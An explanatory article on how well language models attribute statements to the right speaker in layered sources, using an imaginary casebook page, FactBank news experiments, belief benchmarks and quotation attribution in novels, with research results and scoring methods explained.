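# Can language models track who said what inside a single source?

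## What a layered source is and how a model can get it wrong

A layered source is a single document that contains the words or claims of more than one person or body, some nested inside others. Examples include a news article that quotes a minister, a court opinion, an annotated classic, and a web page with readers' comments below an article. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often process such documents because people ask them to summarise judgments, answer questions from web pages and report what somebody said. To do this well, a model has to track who said what in the document.

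A casebook, in which an editor reprints court opinions for law students, has more layers than most documents. Here is part of a page from an imaginary one, *Cases on Negligence*, with an extract from the equally imaginary *Doyle v. Marsh Haulage*:

> *Lawyers still cite the next opinion, though few later courts have followed it. (Ed.)*
>
> HARMON, J. A truck rolled down Mill Street and struck the plaintiff, Doyle. In her brief she argues:
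>
> > The driver had ample time to act. Ana Duarte, who stood beside the truck, testified through an interpreter: "The brake had been off for an hour."
>
> We cannot accept that account. According to the driver's log, he arrived twenty minutes before the accident.

The "J." stands for "Judge", and a brief is a party's written argument to the court. In print, the lines from Doyle's brief form an indented block without quotation marks.

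A speaker is the person or body to whom a statement belongs, whether spoken or written. The sentence about the brake reaches the student through five speakers, and their order, from the outermost inwards, is its attribution chain:

1. The editor vouches that Harmon issued this opinion and that the book reproduces it fairly.
2. Harmon vouches that Doyle's brief contains the indented lines. In his own voice he adds what the driver's log shows.
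3. Doyle (in practice, her lawyer) vouches that Duarte gave this testimony, and argues that it is true.
4. The interpreter vouches that the English sentence means what Duarte said, and for nothing about the truck.
5. Duarte vouches for the brake.

Only Duarte claims to have been there. The chain could also be longer. The U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* describes relay interpretation, which courts use when nobody can interpret a rare language directly into English. For example, one interpreter turns Mixtec into Spanish, and a second turns the Spanish into English.

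Evidence law deals with chains like this. Hearsay is, roughly, an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. *Rule 805* of the Tennessee Courts admits hearsay within hearsay only if each statement in the chain qualifies separately. The official comment gives the example of a nurse's record of what a patient said, which contains two statements, the nurse's and the patient's. According to the notes to the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), courts should weigh a witness's perception, memory and narration. Duarte may have misjudged the hour, misremembered it or described it badly, and each person who passes on the account can add another mistake.

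### Speaker, cue and content

Linguists who annotate reported statements usually divide each one into parts. Pareti's *PARC 3.0*, a collection of about 20,000 such statements from the *Wall Street Journal*, marks the source (here, the speaker), the content (what the speaker said or thought) and the cue (the words that link the two). The first cue in Harmon's opinion is "argues", and its content is the whole indented block. Inside that block, "testified" is a second cue, and its content is the sentence about the brake.

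Pareti counted 527 different verbs used as cues, 40% of which served as a cue only once, so a ready-made list of verbs like "said" and "claimed" will miss many. Other cues are phrases such as "according to", adverbs such as "reportedly", or just a colon. Nearly 8% of the statements have no explicit speaker, and 72% are paraphrases, with no quotation marks to show where the content starts and stops. Later annotation schemes record more detail. For example, *FactAppeal* (2025) distinguishes verbatim speech from paraphrase, named speakers from unnamed ones, and types of speaker such as experts and witnesses.

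Sometimes the grammatical subject of the cue is a document. If Harmon had written "the brief argues", the speaker would still be Doyle. In *An Attribution Relations Corpus for Political News*, Newell, Margolin and Ruths told their annotators that when a sentence allows both readings, they should credit the person or company that composed the message rather than the press release that carried it.

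A nested source is a speaker whose statement reaches the reader only through another speaker's report of it. Harmon, Doyle, the interpreter and Duarte are all nested sources in the casebook. The idea and its notation go back at least to Wiebe, Wilson and Cardie (2004), in *Annotating Expressions of Opinions and Emotions in Language*. In their example, "'The U.S. fears a spill-over,' said Xirao-Nima", they write the source of the fear as ⟨writer, Xirao-Nima, U.S.⟩, meaning that according to the writer, according to Xirao-Nima, the U.S. fears a spill-over. In the same notation, the source of the brake sentence is ⟨editor, Harmon, Doyle, interpreter, Duarte⟩. Wiebe, Wilson and Cardie also caution that when a writer reports that Sue thinks an election was fair, the reader does not know what Sue thinks, only what the writer says she thinks.

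Nesting is common even in ordinary journalism. In the articles that Pareti's annotators checked for it, more than 20% of attributions were nested inside another. Only 1.7% of the nested attributions were direct quotations, compared with 16% of the rest, so nested attributions usually lack quotation marks, the most obvious clue to where one person's words end. Newell and colleagues left nested attributions out of their collection, partly because they wanted to study what journalists themselves report and partly because nested attributions are much harder to model.

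### Who chose the words and who made the claim

The word "speaker" covers several roles that different people can fill. In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman separated the animator, who voices the words, from the author, who chose them, and the principal, whose position they state. In casual talk one person is all three. Goffman's exceptions include reading a deposition aloud and translating a speech as someone gives it.

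The interpreter in Doyle's case is one of those exceptions. She chose and spoke the English words, but Duarte made the claim. In *Interpreting at the Witness Stand*, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California tells interpreters to use the same grammatical person as the witness, so "I saw it" from the interpreter means that the witness saw it. When interpreters need to speak for themselves, they switch to the third person, as in "The interpreter stands corrected, your Honor." A reader who did not know the convention would attribute the first statement to the interpreter and the second to the witness.

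The interpreter's words are often the only record of what a witness said. Norton Tooby's *Criminal Defense of Immigrants*, a manual for American lawyers, warns that the court reporter's transcript holds only the English, and advises counsel to tape the interpretation in case of an appeal. In Saint Lucia, a legal provision published by the Attorney General's Chambers requires transcribers to give non-English answers only in the interpreter's words. If the case depended on whether Duarte meant the handbrake or the foot brake, the quotation in the casebook could not settle it, because the interpreter chose the word "brake".

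Editors, by contrast, choose which passages to print and may think them wrong. Librarians also distinguish these roles. The Library of Congress' *MARC Code List for Relators*, a set of codes for the people connected with a work, has separate codes for the editor of a compilation, who selects and assembles other people's works, for a translator, and for a "commentator for written text", who supplies explanatory notes. It also has a code for a person quoted at length in a work they did not contribute to. One person can hold two of these roles, as the casebook's editor does, since she selected Harmon's opinion and also wrote the note above it. She is responsible for the note but not for the ruling, which the note suggests she has doubts about. A catalogue attaches these roles to the whole book, so it cannot settle who is responsible for a given sentence.

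### What reaches the model

A language model receives a document as a stream of tokens, which are short strings of characters (a word, part of a word, a comma) that software has converted into numbers. Indentation, italics and type size survive only if someone has first turned them into text or markup, such as a quotation mark, a line break or an HTML tag. Strip the layout from the casebook page and the middle of it becomes:

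> In her brief she argues: The driver had ample time to act. Ana Duarte, who stood beside the truck, testified through an interpreter: "The brake had been off for an hour." We cannot accept that account.

A careful reader can work out that "we" must be the court, since Doyle would be unlikely to reject her own witness. But the indent that used to show this is gone, so the reader has to infer it from the meaning.

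Newell and colleagues ran into this problem with real news pages, where many block quotations were marked only by page styling. They had to add quotation marks before the plain text made sense. Zhong, Naradowsky and colleagues (2024), in *Who Said What*, criticise earlier work on novels for running paragraphs together, because a new paragraph in a dialogue often signals a new speaker.

A model can also receive layout as an image. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says its software supplies each page of a PDF as both extracted text and an image. But according to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude*, Claude analyses visual elements only in PDFs of 100 pages or fewer, and processes those of 101 to 1,000 pages as text alone. Claude would therefore not see the indents in an 800-page casebook.

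Often the model does not receive the whole document. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first cuts each document in a collection into passages, often called chunks. It then searches the collection and gives the model the passages it finds to answer from. *Tessera* (2026) describes the standard version for web pages: one program flattens the page to text, another cuts the text into fixed-length windows, and the model receives the few windows that rank highest for the question.

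Suppose one window runs from "The driver had ample time" to "for an hour." It mentions a witness and an interpreter, but not Doyle, who makes the argument, or Harmon, who rejects it. The next window opens with "We cannot accept that account" but doesn't identify the account. Some systems therefore store provenance with each passage, which is a record of where a statement came from. The record consists of the statement's attribution chain, its place in the text, and its container (the work that carries it).

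Keeping the markup might help, but the evidence is mixed. *HtmlRAG* (2024) argues that HTML works better for RAG than plain text because converting to plain text loses information. *PIXELRAG* (2026) found that a system that searched and read raw HTML did worse than one that used plain text on nearly every benchmark. Search worked about as well or slightly better with HTML, but the tags overwhelmed the model reading the results. The two findings may be compatible, since *Tessera* describes HTML-based methods as pruning the markup first. *PIXELRAG* favours screenshots, which preserve the layout and use a fixed number of tokens, about 875 per image tile. However, its benchmarks score answers to questions, so a system could improve on them without getting better at telling Harmon from Doyle.

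### Five kinds of error

Here are five ways in which a model could get the casebook page wrong.

| Error | What a model might write | What the page supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | Doyle testified that the brake had been off for an hour. | Duarte testified. Doyle repeated the testimony in her brief. |
| Lost attribution | The truck's brake had been off for an hour. | One witness said so. |
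| Wrong container | According to the trial transcript, Duarte testified that the brake had been off for an hour. | The words come from a casebook. Nobody has shown the model a transcript. |
| Altered quotation | Duarte said, "The handbrake was off for over an hour." | The quoted sentence has "brake", "had been" and "an hour". |
| Wrong stance | Judge Harmon accepted that the brake had been off for an hour. | Harmon quoted the claim in order to reject it. |

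A model can misattribute a statement by naming the wrong speaker or the wrong container. One common way to get the speaker wrong is to stop too early in the chain of sources. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) reports that the strongest model tested on FactBank, a collection of annotated news, often named the text's author when the right answer was a nested source. Naming the wrong container matters even when the speaker is right, because editors cut opinions to fit, and a lawyer who reads "according to the trial transcript" will assume that somebody has checked the transcript.

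Lost attribution is probably the hardest of the five to notice, because the sentence has no name to check and may even be true.

A quotation counts as altered if it differs from the text the model received. The English sentence in the casebook is already a translation, but a model that copies it exactly has not altered it. If Duarte testified in Portuguese, a model that translated the line back into Portuguese and put it in quotation marks would have invented a quotation. Nobody could correct it, because there is no recording of the trial.

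Wrong stance borders on lost attribution. If Harmon had quoted Doyle without comment, crediting the claim to Harmon would be lost attribution, because a claim he only reports would appear as his own view. But Harmon rejects the claim, so crediting it to him reverses his ruling. Sometimes the cue shows the stance. Pareti contrasts "John doubts that Mary said she will come back" with "John announced that Mary said she will come back", where the outer verb changes how far a reader should trust what follows. *eRST* (2024), a scheme for annotating how the parts of a text relate, has separate labels for positive and negative attribution. But Harmon's verb, "argues", is neutral, and he rejects the claim two sentences later, outside the quotation and perhaps outside the passage that a RAG system retrieves.

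A model can also make more than one of these errors at once. The sentence "The court in *Doyle* noted that few later courts had followed it" credits the editor's remark to Harmon and moves it from the casebook into the opinion. Harmon could not have made that remark in the opinion, because it describes what courts did afterward.

### Reading, remembering and citing

People tend to use the same name for three different abilities. The first is finding the speaker in a text. Zhong and colleagues define it for novels as matching each quotation to a name from a list of characters, using the surrounding paragraphs as evidence. The text may give the name next to the quotation ("replied Elizabeth"), only a pronoun or a description ("said the irritated man"), or nothing, in which case the reader has to follow whose turn it is to speak.

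A model can also identify a speaker from memory instead of by reading the source. Given a famous line from *Pride and Prejudice* without the book, a model may well name the character who speaks it, because the novel was in its training data. No model could do that for Duarte. A famous text is therefore a poor test of reading, since a right answer can come from either memory or reading.

Much of the recent literature uses "attribution" to mean citing the right document. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023), for example, uses it for a model's capacity to back its claims with references. Pareti uses it for the link between a statement and its speaker, so a good "attribution score" could mean that a model cites the right documents or that it matches statements to the right speakers.

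The formal definitions show the gap between citing the right document and naming the right speaker. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) treats a citation as a link from a statement *s* to a document *a* in the set *A* of retrieved documents. Zhong and colleagues define their task as linking a quotation *q* to a name *l* in the set *L* of characters. If a system has retrieved only the casebook page, *A* has one member, so a model that cites the page after every sentence will never cite the wrong document. The model may still have confused all five members of *L*.

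*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) gives a better-known test that comes somewhat closer to identifying the speaker. A statement is attributable to a text *P* if an ordinary hearer would agree to "According to *P*, ..." followed by the statement. For example, a hurried hearer might agree to "According to *Cases on Negligence*, the brake had been off for an hour" because the book contains the sentence about the brake, while a careful one would object that the book only reports it. The test leaves the decision to the hearer, and its formula has no place to name a person speaking within *P*.

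A single answer can draw on both a source and the model's own knowledge. *CiteEval* (2025) separates the sentences that rest on retrieved passages from those that rest only on what the model already knew. If a model added from its own knowledge that Harmon later joined a higher court, that claim could not be checked against the casebook page.

### How researchers keep score

Many of the experiments in this field report F1, a score from 0 to 100%. Suppose a document contains 10 statements by identifiable speakers. A program lists 8 pairs of statement and speaker, and 6 of them are right. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the right answers that it found, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. F1 combines the two:

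F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 67%

When precision and recall differ, F1 is lower than their ordinary average. A program that lists one of ten correct pairs and nothing else has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. The average of those is 55%, but the F1 is 18%.

Pareti reports results for a program that extracts speaker, cue and content from news, counting an extraction as correct only if all three exactly matched the human annotation. When each step received hand-made annotations as input, the program reached 85% precision and 79% recall, an F1 of 82%. When it had to use the output of its own earlier steps, precision fell to 78% and recall to 65%, an F1 of 71%. Zhong and colleagues instead report accuracy, the share of quotations given the right name, because their program receives quotations already marked and doesn't have to find them.

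These scores all depend on what the researchers count as a match. A model that answers ⟨editor, Harmon, Doyle, Duarte⟩ has missed only the interpreter. That answer gets full marks if only the last speaker counts, but if the whole chain must match, it scores zero, the same as an answer that names only Harmon.

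## News sentences that report what others believe

An experiment that Murzaku and Rambow published in February 2025 is probably the most direct test of nested sources. They gave seven language models sentences from news articles and asked who presented each event as true, false or uncertain. The models did fairly well when the answer was the journalist and badly when it was someone whose view the journalist was reporting. It is harder to say how badly, because the scoring also penalises mistakes unrelated to speakers.

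### What FactBank records

The sentences come from FactBank, a collection of 208 news documents in which human annotators labelled 8,837 events. An event is roughly anything a text presents as happening or being the case, usually with a verb ("said") or a noun ("acquisition"). In *From structure to interpretation*, Saurí and Pustejovsky explain the collection's premise that an event is a fact only according to somebody. The annotators therefore recorded whether each relevant source affirmed the event, denied it or took no position, and how certain the source was.

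Murzaku and Rambow illustrate the task with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." It has two events and three correct answers:

| Source | Event | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Author | said | true |
| Author | phasing | unknown |
| Trurit Inc. | phasing | true |

The author asserts that the company made the statement, but not that the routers are being phased out. A model that labelled "phasing" as true according to the author would have failed to attribute the claim to the company.

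Sources can also contradict each other. In one of Saurí and Pustejovsky's examples, the newspaper *Izvestiya* said that G-7 leaders pretended everything was OK in Russia's economy. The claim that everything was OK is true according to the leaders and false according to *Izvestiya*, and the author takes no position. This example is a short version of the casebook page, with the newspaper in Harmon's place.

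Human annotators mostly agreed about such sentences. They worked in three steps, and Saurí and Pustejovsky measured agreement on each with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.88 on finding the cues, 0.95 on choosing the source that each cue introduces, and 0.82 on labelling each source's position. The Linguistic Data Consortium's catalogue page for the released collection, *FactBank 1.0*, gives a kappa of 0.81.

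Saurí and Pustejovsky examined a sample of the disagreements over labels and found that about two thirds came from ambiguous sentences. One of these cites an investigator on a woman whom the authorities want to question and who allegedly travelled with a man called Kopp. The investigator may have said both things, or only that she travelled with Kopp. Careful reading would not settle which, so even a perfect model would not score 100%.

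### The experiment

Murzaku and Rambow's test set has 280 sentences and 1,326 correct answers of the kind in the Trurit table. They tried two set-ups. In the "unified" set-up, a single prompt explained FactBank's rules and asked a large model to find the events, identify the sources and assign the labels, reasoning step by step. In the "hybrid" set-up, DeBERTa, a smaller language model they had trained only to find events, first listed the events in the sentence. The large model then received the sentence and the list, identified the sources and assigned the labels. DeBERTa found events with an F1 of 89.0%, against 83.3% for the best of the three large models they tried on that task.

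An answer counted only if the source, the event and the label all matched FactBank's. The author score covers answers in which the source is the author, and the nested score covers those in which it is anybody else. These are the F1 scores, in per cent:

| Model | Author, unified | Author, hybrid | Nested, unified | Nested, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 73.2 | 78.9 | 18.9 | 19.2 |
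| DeepSeek R1 | 71.1 | 77.6 | 24.1 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.7 | 77.6 | 19.7 | 21.4 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 70.9 | 75.2 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 65.9 | 73.2 | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4 | 66.0 | 14.4 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.4 | 65.3 | 17.1 | 18.2 |

The best author score was o1's 78.9%, above the previous record of 76.6% set by a model trained specifically on this task. The best nested score was R1's 25.3%. In the hybrid set-up, every model scored at least 46 points lower on nested sources than on the author.

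The model with the best author score, o1, came fifth on nested sources, behind GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before answering. The nested rankings may not mean much, though, because the scores are close together and Murzaku and Rambow ran each model only once, partly to limit cost.

### How much of the gap is about the speaker

R1 may have named the right speaker more often than its nested score of 25.3% suggests. If a model gets the first two Trurit answers right but then writes that "phasing" is *probably* true for Trurit Inc., its nested score for that sentence is zero, even though it attached the right event to the right speaker.

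Murzaku and Rambow sorted the errors that R1 made on nested sources in the hybrid set-up:

| Error | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | 123 | 38% |
| Missed event | 77 | 24% |
| Spurious event | 73 | 22% |
| Wrong label | 53 | 16% |

(A table in the paper's appendix swaps the last two counts, which doesn't change the share for wrong sources.) So about 62% of the errors did not involve naming the wrong source. Many of the missed and spurious events may have come from DeBERTa, which supplied the list of events, rather than from R1. Some of the label errors involve fine distinctions. In "Mary offered to buy an apple", for example, FactBank labels the buying "unknown", because an offer leaves open whether she will buy one. R1 tended to label such events true or probable.

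Some of the 123 source errors are also less serious than they sound. In 13 of them, FactBank's answer was the pronoun "it" and R1 named the entity instead, which most readers would prefer. Another 50 involve the author. Murzaku and Rambow write that the most common mistake was naming the author when a nested source was right, but they label the 50 in their table as cases in which the author was the right answer. If their text is correct, these 50 errors matter most here.

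FactBank identifies each source by a single word, so Trurit Inc. is just "Inc.", and a model that wrote out the full name would be marked wrong. Murzaku and Rambow had GPT-4o convert the names into FactBank's style before scoring, which raised R1's nested score from 17.5% to 25.3%. The score rose to 27.1% when GPT-4o could compare each name with the correct answer and decide whether both referred to the same entity.

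That last figure also shows that naming conventions cannot explain most of the gap. Trouble with events cannot explain it either, because author answers must also match on event and label, and R1 still scored 77.6% on them. Adding DeBERTa raised the author score by 5.9 points on average but the nested score by only 2.0. Nested answers are presumably harder because the model must also find the other speaker, work out which events belong to that speaker, and judge how far the speaker commits to them. The experiment did not score speaker identification separately, so it does not show how often R1 would confuse Duarte with Doyle.

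The human figures are not a benchmark either. The annotators who reached 0.95 on sources were given the cues and usually picked from a short list of candidates that software had generated from the grammar. The models had to produce every part of the answer themselves.

*FactAppeal* reports a much higher score, using a more lenient scoring rule. It tests whether models can mark sources, claims and other details in a dataset of 3,226 news sentences. The best model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 that the researchers had trained on the task, reached an average F1 of 73% across all the categories. It earned credit word by word, so a nearly correct answer still scored. The task is also easier because a model doesn't have to work out who was reporting whom. For example, in one sentence a relative of a missing crew member speaks to a television channel, according to the AP news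 agency. The annotation marks the relative and the AP as sources and the channel as the recipient.

### Whether a model can let a false belief stand

A second line of research tests whether models can distinguish what somebody believes from what is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested 15 models on KaBLE, a set of 13 tasks about fact, belief and knowledge. A journal version followed in November 2025, with 24 models and 13,000 questions. One task takes the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

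When a user's belief was false, models often made the mistake of correcting it instead of confirming that the user held it. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release on the journal version, models from GPT-4o (May 2024) onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely.

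The result for third-person beliefs ("Mary believes that...") has received less attention, but it is more relevant to reading news. Newer models lost only 1.6% in accuracy there, compared with 15.5% for older ones. So by 2025 models could usually accept that someone believes something false, provided the question named the person and stated the belief. In FactBank, the model has to identify the person itself and decide which parts of the sentence to attribute to them. KaBLE tests whether a model accepts an attribution it is given, so a model could get a perfect score and still credit Duarte's testimony to Doyle.

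Even the first-person failure may be less basic than it looks, because its size depends on the wording. Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated that task in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, testing 10 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and replacing "believe" with 17 other expressions in turn. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points lower on false claims than on true ones. With "vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower, and with "seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher.

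Nguyen and Salim argue that the models were instead judging whether X is true. In 43% of a sample of written reasoning, the models mainly checked the claim. On false claims, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. That gap could reflect which prompts invite checking, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. When they told the models not to check facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for expressions such as "believe" and "think". When they told the models to check facts, it fell to 37.2%. This is good evidence that much of the failure comes from misreading the task. It doesn't explain all of the failure, since accuracy on "vaguely remember" reached only 62.0% even with the instruction not to check facts. Nguyen and Salim also tested no closed models, such as GPT or Claude.

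Murzaku and Rambow already told the models in their prompts that the author of a sentence might not share a source's view, so the models' low scores on nested beliefs are less likely to come from a missing instruction.

### Newer models

All seven models in the FactBank experiment date from early 2025 or before, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. There seems to be no published rerun of the nested test on models from late 2025 or 2026, so the 25.3% figure may not reflect what current models can do. The most similar newer studies use easier questions.

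Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether models treat a report differently from a fact. Each item described a situation, such as wet ground and people with umbrellas, and asked how likely some conclusion was, such as that it had rained. The model then received another piece of information, worded as something "you learned" or something "someone said". In 13 of 15 configurations (each a model run in a particular way), the "someone said" wording moved the model's estimate 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less in the expected direction than the "you learned" wording did. The "you learned" wording moved it by 16.1 to 28.9 points. The 13 include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

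So current models do respond to the words "someone said". Jhang had no human estimates to compare with, so it is unknown whether the models discount the report by a sensible amount. In some configurations, the reported wording also made the estimate move in the wrong direction more often, which is not what a cautious reader would do. And because the speaker is always an anonymous "someone", the test can't show whether models confuse one speaker with another.

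Another benchmark, *OmniToM* (2026), covers more deeply nested beliefs, but in stories. Its labels range from the narrator's facts to one character's belief about a second character's belief about a third. They also record whether a character learned something by seeing it or by hearing it from someone.

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), which corrects an earlier mistake. The paper studied teams of three AI agents that planned a trip together, in which the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. When the agents could read each other's messages, the measured rate of false statements rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which made it look as if the error were spreading through the team. But GPT-4o mini, the model used to measure the rate, had instructions to flag anything incompatible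 with the facts, so it also flagged sentences like "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona", in which an agent correctly reports another agent's error.

Rodrigues then had three models from different companies sort the same outputs again, this time separating what an agent asserted from what it attributed to another source. The increase disappeared when Rodrigues counted only assertions. By majority vote, the models classed 49 of 50 messages from the booking agent's two teammates as attributing the wrong destination to someone else, and the other as stating the correct destination. The models agreed fairly well on whether an agent had asserted a false value (kappa 0.76).

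This is a version of the distinction in the Trurit sentence, and the judges seem to have handled it well once Rodrigues asked for it. But no human has checked their labels, so the judges could all be making the same mistakes. The messages were probably also easy to read, because the agents, unlike journalists, were instructed to point out discrepancies explicitly.

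## Dialogue in novels, and quotations recalled from memory

Software identifies speakers far more reliably in novels than in news. The best published system names the right character for 94.5% of the quotations in a set of classic novels, while the best score for nested sources in the FactBank experiment was 25.3%. The two figures measure different things, and much of the gap is probably because the novel task is easy. Researchers mark the quotations in advance, supply a list of the characters and ask for only one name per quotation. In a 2026 test that asked models to name a quotation's author from memory, the strongest model was right about a quarter of the time.

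### Three kinds of quotation

Most of this research uses the Project Dialogism Novel Corpus. *The Project Dialogism Novel Corpus* (Vishnubhotla, Hammond and Hirst, 2022) introduced it with 35,978 quotations from 22 complete novels, five of them by Jane Austen. The corpus grew to 28 novels in June 2023. Two literature students annotated each novel separately, then resolved their disagreements. For each quotation they recorded the speaker, the characters who can hear it, the people it mentions, and any words outside the quotation that identify the speaker. The corpus also lists each novel's characters with their aliases, such as "Lizzy" for Elizabeth Bennet.

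The annotators sorted the quotations into three kinds, which all occur in *Pride and Prejudice*:

| Kind | What the narrator provides | Example | Speaker | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The speaker's name | "You must not be too severe upon yourself," replied Elizabeth | Elizabeth Bennet | 33% |
| Anaphoric | A pronoun or description | he soon afterwards added: "How long did you say he was at Rosings?" | George Wickham | 29% |
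| Implicit | Nothing | "But not before they went to Brighton?" | Elizabeth Bennet | 37% |

In an anaphoric quotation, the narrator refers to the speaker by a pronoun or description, so the reader may have to infer who is speaking. The first line of dialogue in *Pride and Prejudice* is addressed to "My dear Mr. Bennet" and attributed to "his lady". The reader has to infer that "his" refers to Mr. Bennet and that the speaker is therefore Mrs. Bennet, whom the narrator does not name until Chapter 2.

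Separating characters' words from the author's can prevent false conclusions. *Voices Speaking To and About One Another* (Hammond, Vishnubhotla and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Matthew Jockers, who treated all the text of a novel as its author's and claimed that female novelists generally write about stereotypically feminine themes. An analysis by character found that it was the female characters who discussed those themes, and that women's novels had more female characters.

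In 2022, the available software was good only at attributing explicit quotations. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested a set of hand-written rules and BookNLP, a widely used program for analysing books. Overall accuracy was 62% for the rules and 63% for BookNLP. Both scored at least 94% on explicit quotations but below 50% on the other two kinds. The most common cause of error was coreference resolution, the step that works out which names and pronouns refer to the same person. For example, BookNLP treated "herself", "his" and "Archer" as referring to the same character.

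The rules also made some mistakes. In *The Age of Innocence*, Newland Archer asks his son Dallas, "Your mother?", and Dallas answers. One rule looks for the name of the person addressed in the previous line. It treated "mother" as that person and credited the answer to Dallas's dead mother instead of Dallas.

Speakers may be harder to identify when the narrator is also a character. The four first-person novels among the 22 (*The Gambler*, *The Sign of the Four*, *The Mysterious Affair at Styles* and *The Sun Also Rises*) all scored below average with both programs.

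### Llama-3 on 28 novels

Large language models turned out to be much better at the two harder kinds. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They cut long chapters into overlapping chunks of 4,096 tokens, numbered the quotations in each chunk, and gave the model the chunk with a list of the novel's characters and their aliases. They prompted it to decide who said each quotation, match each speaker to a name on the list, and return only the numbers and names. Where two chunks overlapped, the model also received its earlier answers and could revise them.

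These are the accuracy scores, in per cent, for characters with at least 10 quotations:

| Novels | System | All | Explicit | Anaphoric and implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 22 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 71 | not reported | 70 |
| First 22 | BookNLP+ | 78.5 | 98.6 | 68.9 |
| First 22 | Llama-3 8B | 90.6 | 94.7 | 89.1 |
| Later 6 | BookNLP+ | 79.2 | 93.3 | 69.6 |
| Later 6 | Llama-3 8B | 88.5 | 92.8 | 85.7 |
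| 1 unseen | BookNLP+ | 98.5 | 99.1 | 98.3 |
| 1 unseen | Llama-3 8B | 97.9 | 97.5 | 98.4 |

BookNLP+ is an improved version of BookNLP. The ChatGPT figures come from another group, which asked it about one quotation at a time. Llama-3's whole advantage comes from anaphoric and implicit quotations. It did slightly worse than BookNLP+ on explicit ones, where the speaker's name is next to the quotation.

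The unseen novel is Katie Rush's *Dark Corners*, which was published after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's training data ends. Michel and colleagues annotated its 1,530 quotations themselves. They also tested the larger Llama-3 70B on it, which made only three mistakes in 1,442 quotations. This is the cleanest evidence that these models can identify speakers in a book that wasn't in their training data. But the dialogue in *Dark Corners* must be unusually easy to follow, since BookNLP+ also scored 98.5%, so the result is weak evidence of how Llama-3 would do on an unseen novel as hard as Austen's.

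### A test for memorised books

The other 28 novels are well known, so Llama-3 might have remembered who speaks in them. Michel and colleagues first tried an existing test, which hides a character's name in a passage and asks the model to fill it in. Llama-3 8B averaged only 4%. It scored zero on *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, where GPT-4 had scored 42%. They doubted that the test was sensitive enough for this model and designed another, Corrupted-Speaker-Guessing, in which the passage and the model's memory give different answers:

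1. Take a quotation with the ten sentences before and after it.
2. Replace the speaker's name throughout with a name of the same gender that does not occur in the novel. In one passage from *Persuasion*, Captain Wentworth becomes Captain Stone.
3. Give the model the altered passage with the book's title and author, tell it that it saw the book in training, and ask for the true name of the speaker. If the quotation is explicit, blank out the name beside it.
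4. If the model answers "Stone", count the answer as reasoning, since it can only have got that name from the passage. If it answers "Wentworth", count it as memorisation, since the passage no longer contains that name.

They did this with 100 quotations of each kind from each novel. On *Dark Corners*, 84% of the answers counted as reasoning and none as memorisation, as one would hope. *The Age of Innocence* had the most memorisation, at 27%, against 50% for reasoning. The figures for *Pride and Prejudice* were 23% and 59%. (The remaining answers matched neither name.)

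Michel and colleagues then checked whether Llama-3 had done better in the main experiment on the novels it had memorised best. Across all quotations, the correlation between memorisation and accuracy was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. For anaphoric and implicit quotations it was 0.01. The correlation was significant only for explicit quotations, at 0.34. The correlation between overall accuracy and the reasoning score was 0.52.

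Llama-3 could also have memorised the corpus's labels, which are public. The labels for the six later novels came out after its training data ends, so Michel and colleagues compared them with the labels for six similar novels from the original release. If Llama-3 had memorised the older labels, they should have been more predictable to it. The comparison showed no significant difference, although with only six pairs it could easily have missed a small one.

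These checks make it unlikely that Llama-3 scored 90.6% mainly by recall, but memory may still have played a part. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the model gave the remembered name almost a quarter of the time when the passage pointed to another, though asking for the "true" name may have encouraged that. In the main experiment, the passage and the memory agree, so nobody can tell which one the model used. A correlation across novels could also hide an effect of memory if the best-remembered books are harder than average. *The Age of Innocence*, for example, was among the hardest for the 2022 software, which got about 45% of the novel's quotations right.

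The finding may not carry over to larger models either. Michel and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might rely more on memory, and GPT-4's score on *Dorian Gray* suggests that they have memorized more text.

### Scoring many quotations together

Llama-3 took between ten minutes and an hour per novel, which is too slow for a large library. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, August 2026) describes a system that is more accurate and over 1,000 times faster. It uses ModernBERT, a type of language model called an encoder. Encoders do not write text. They turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context.

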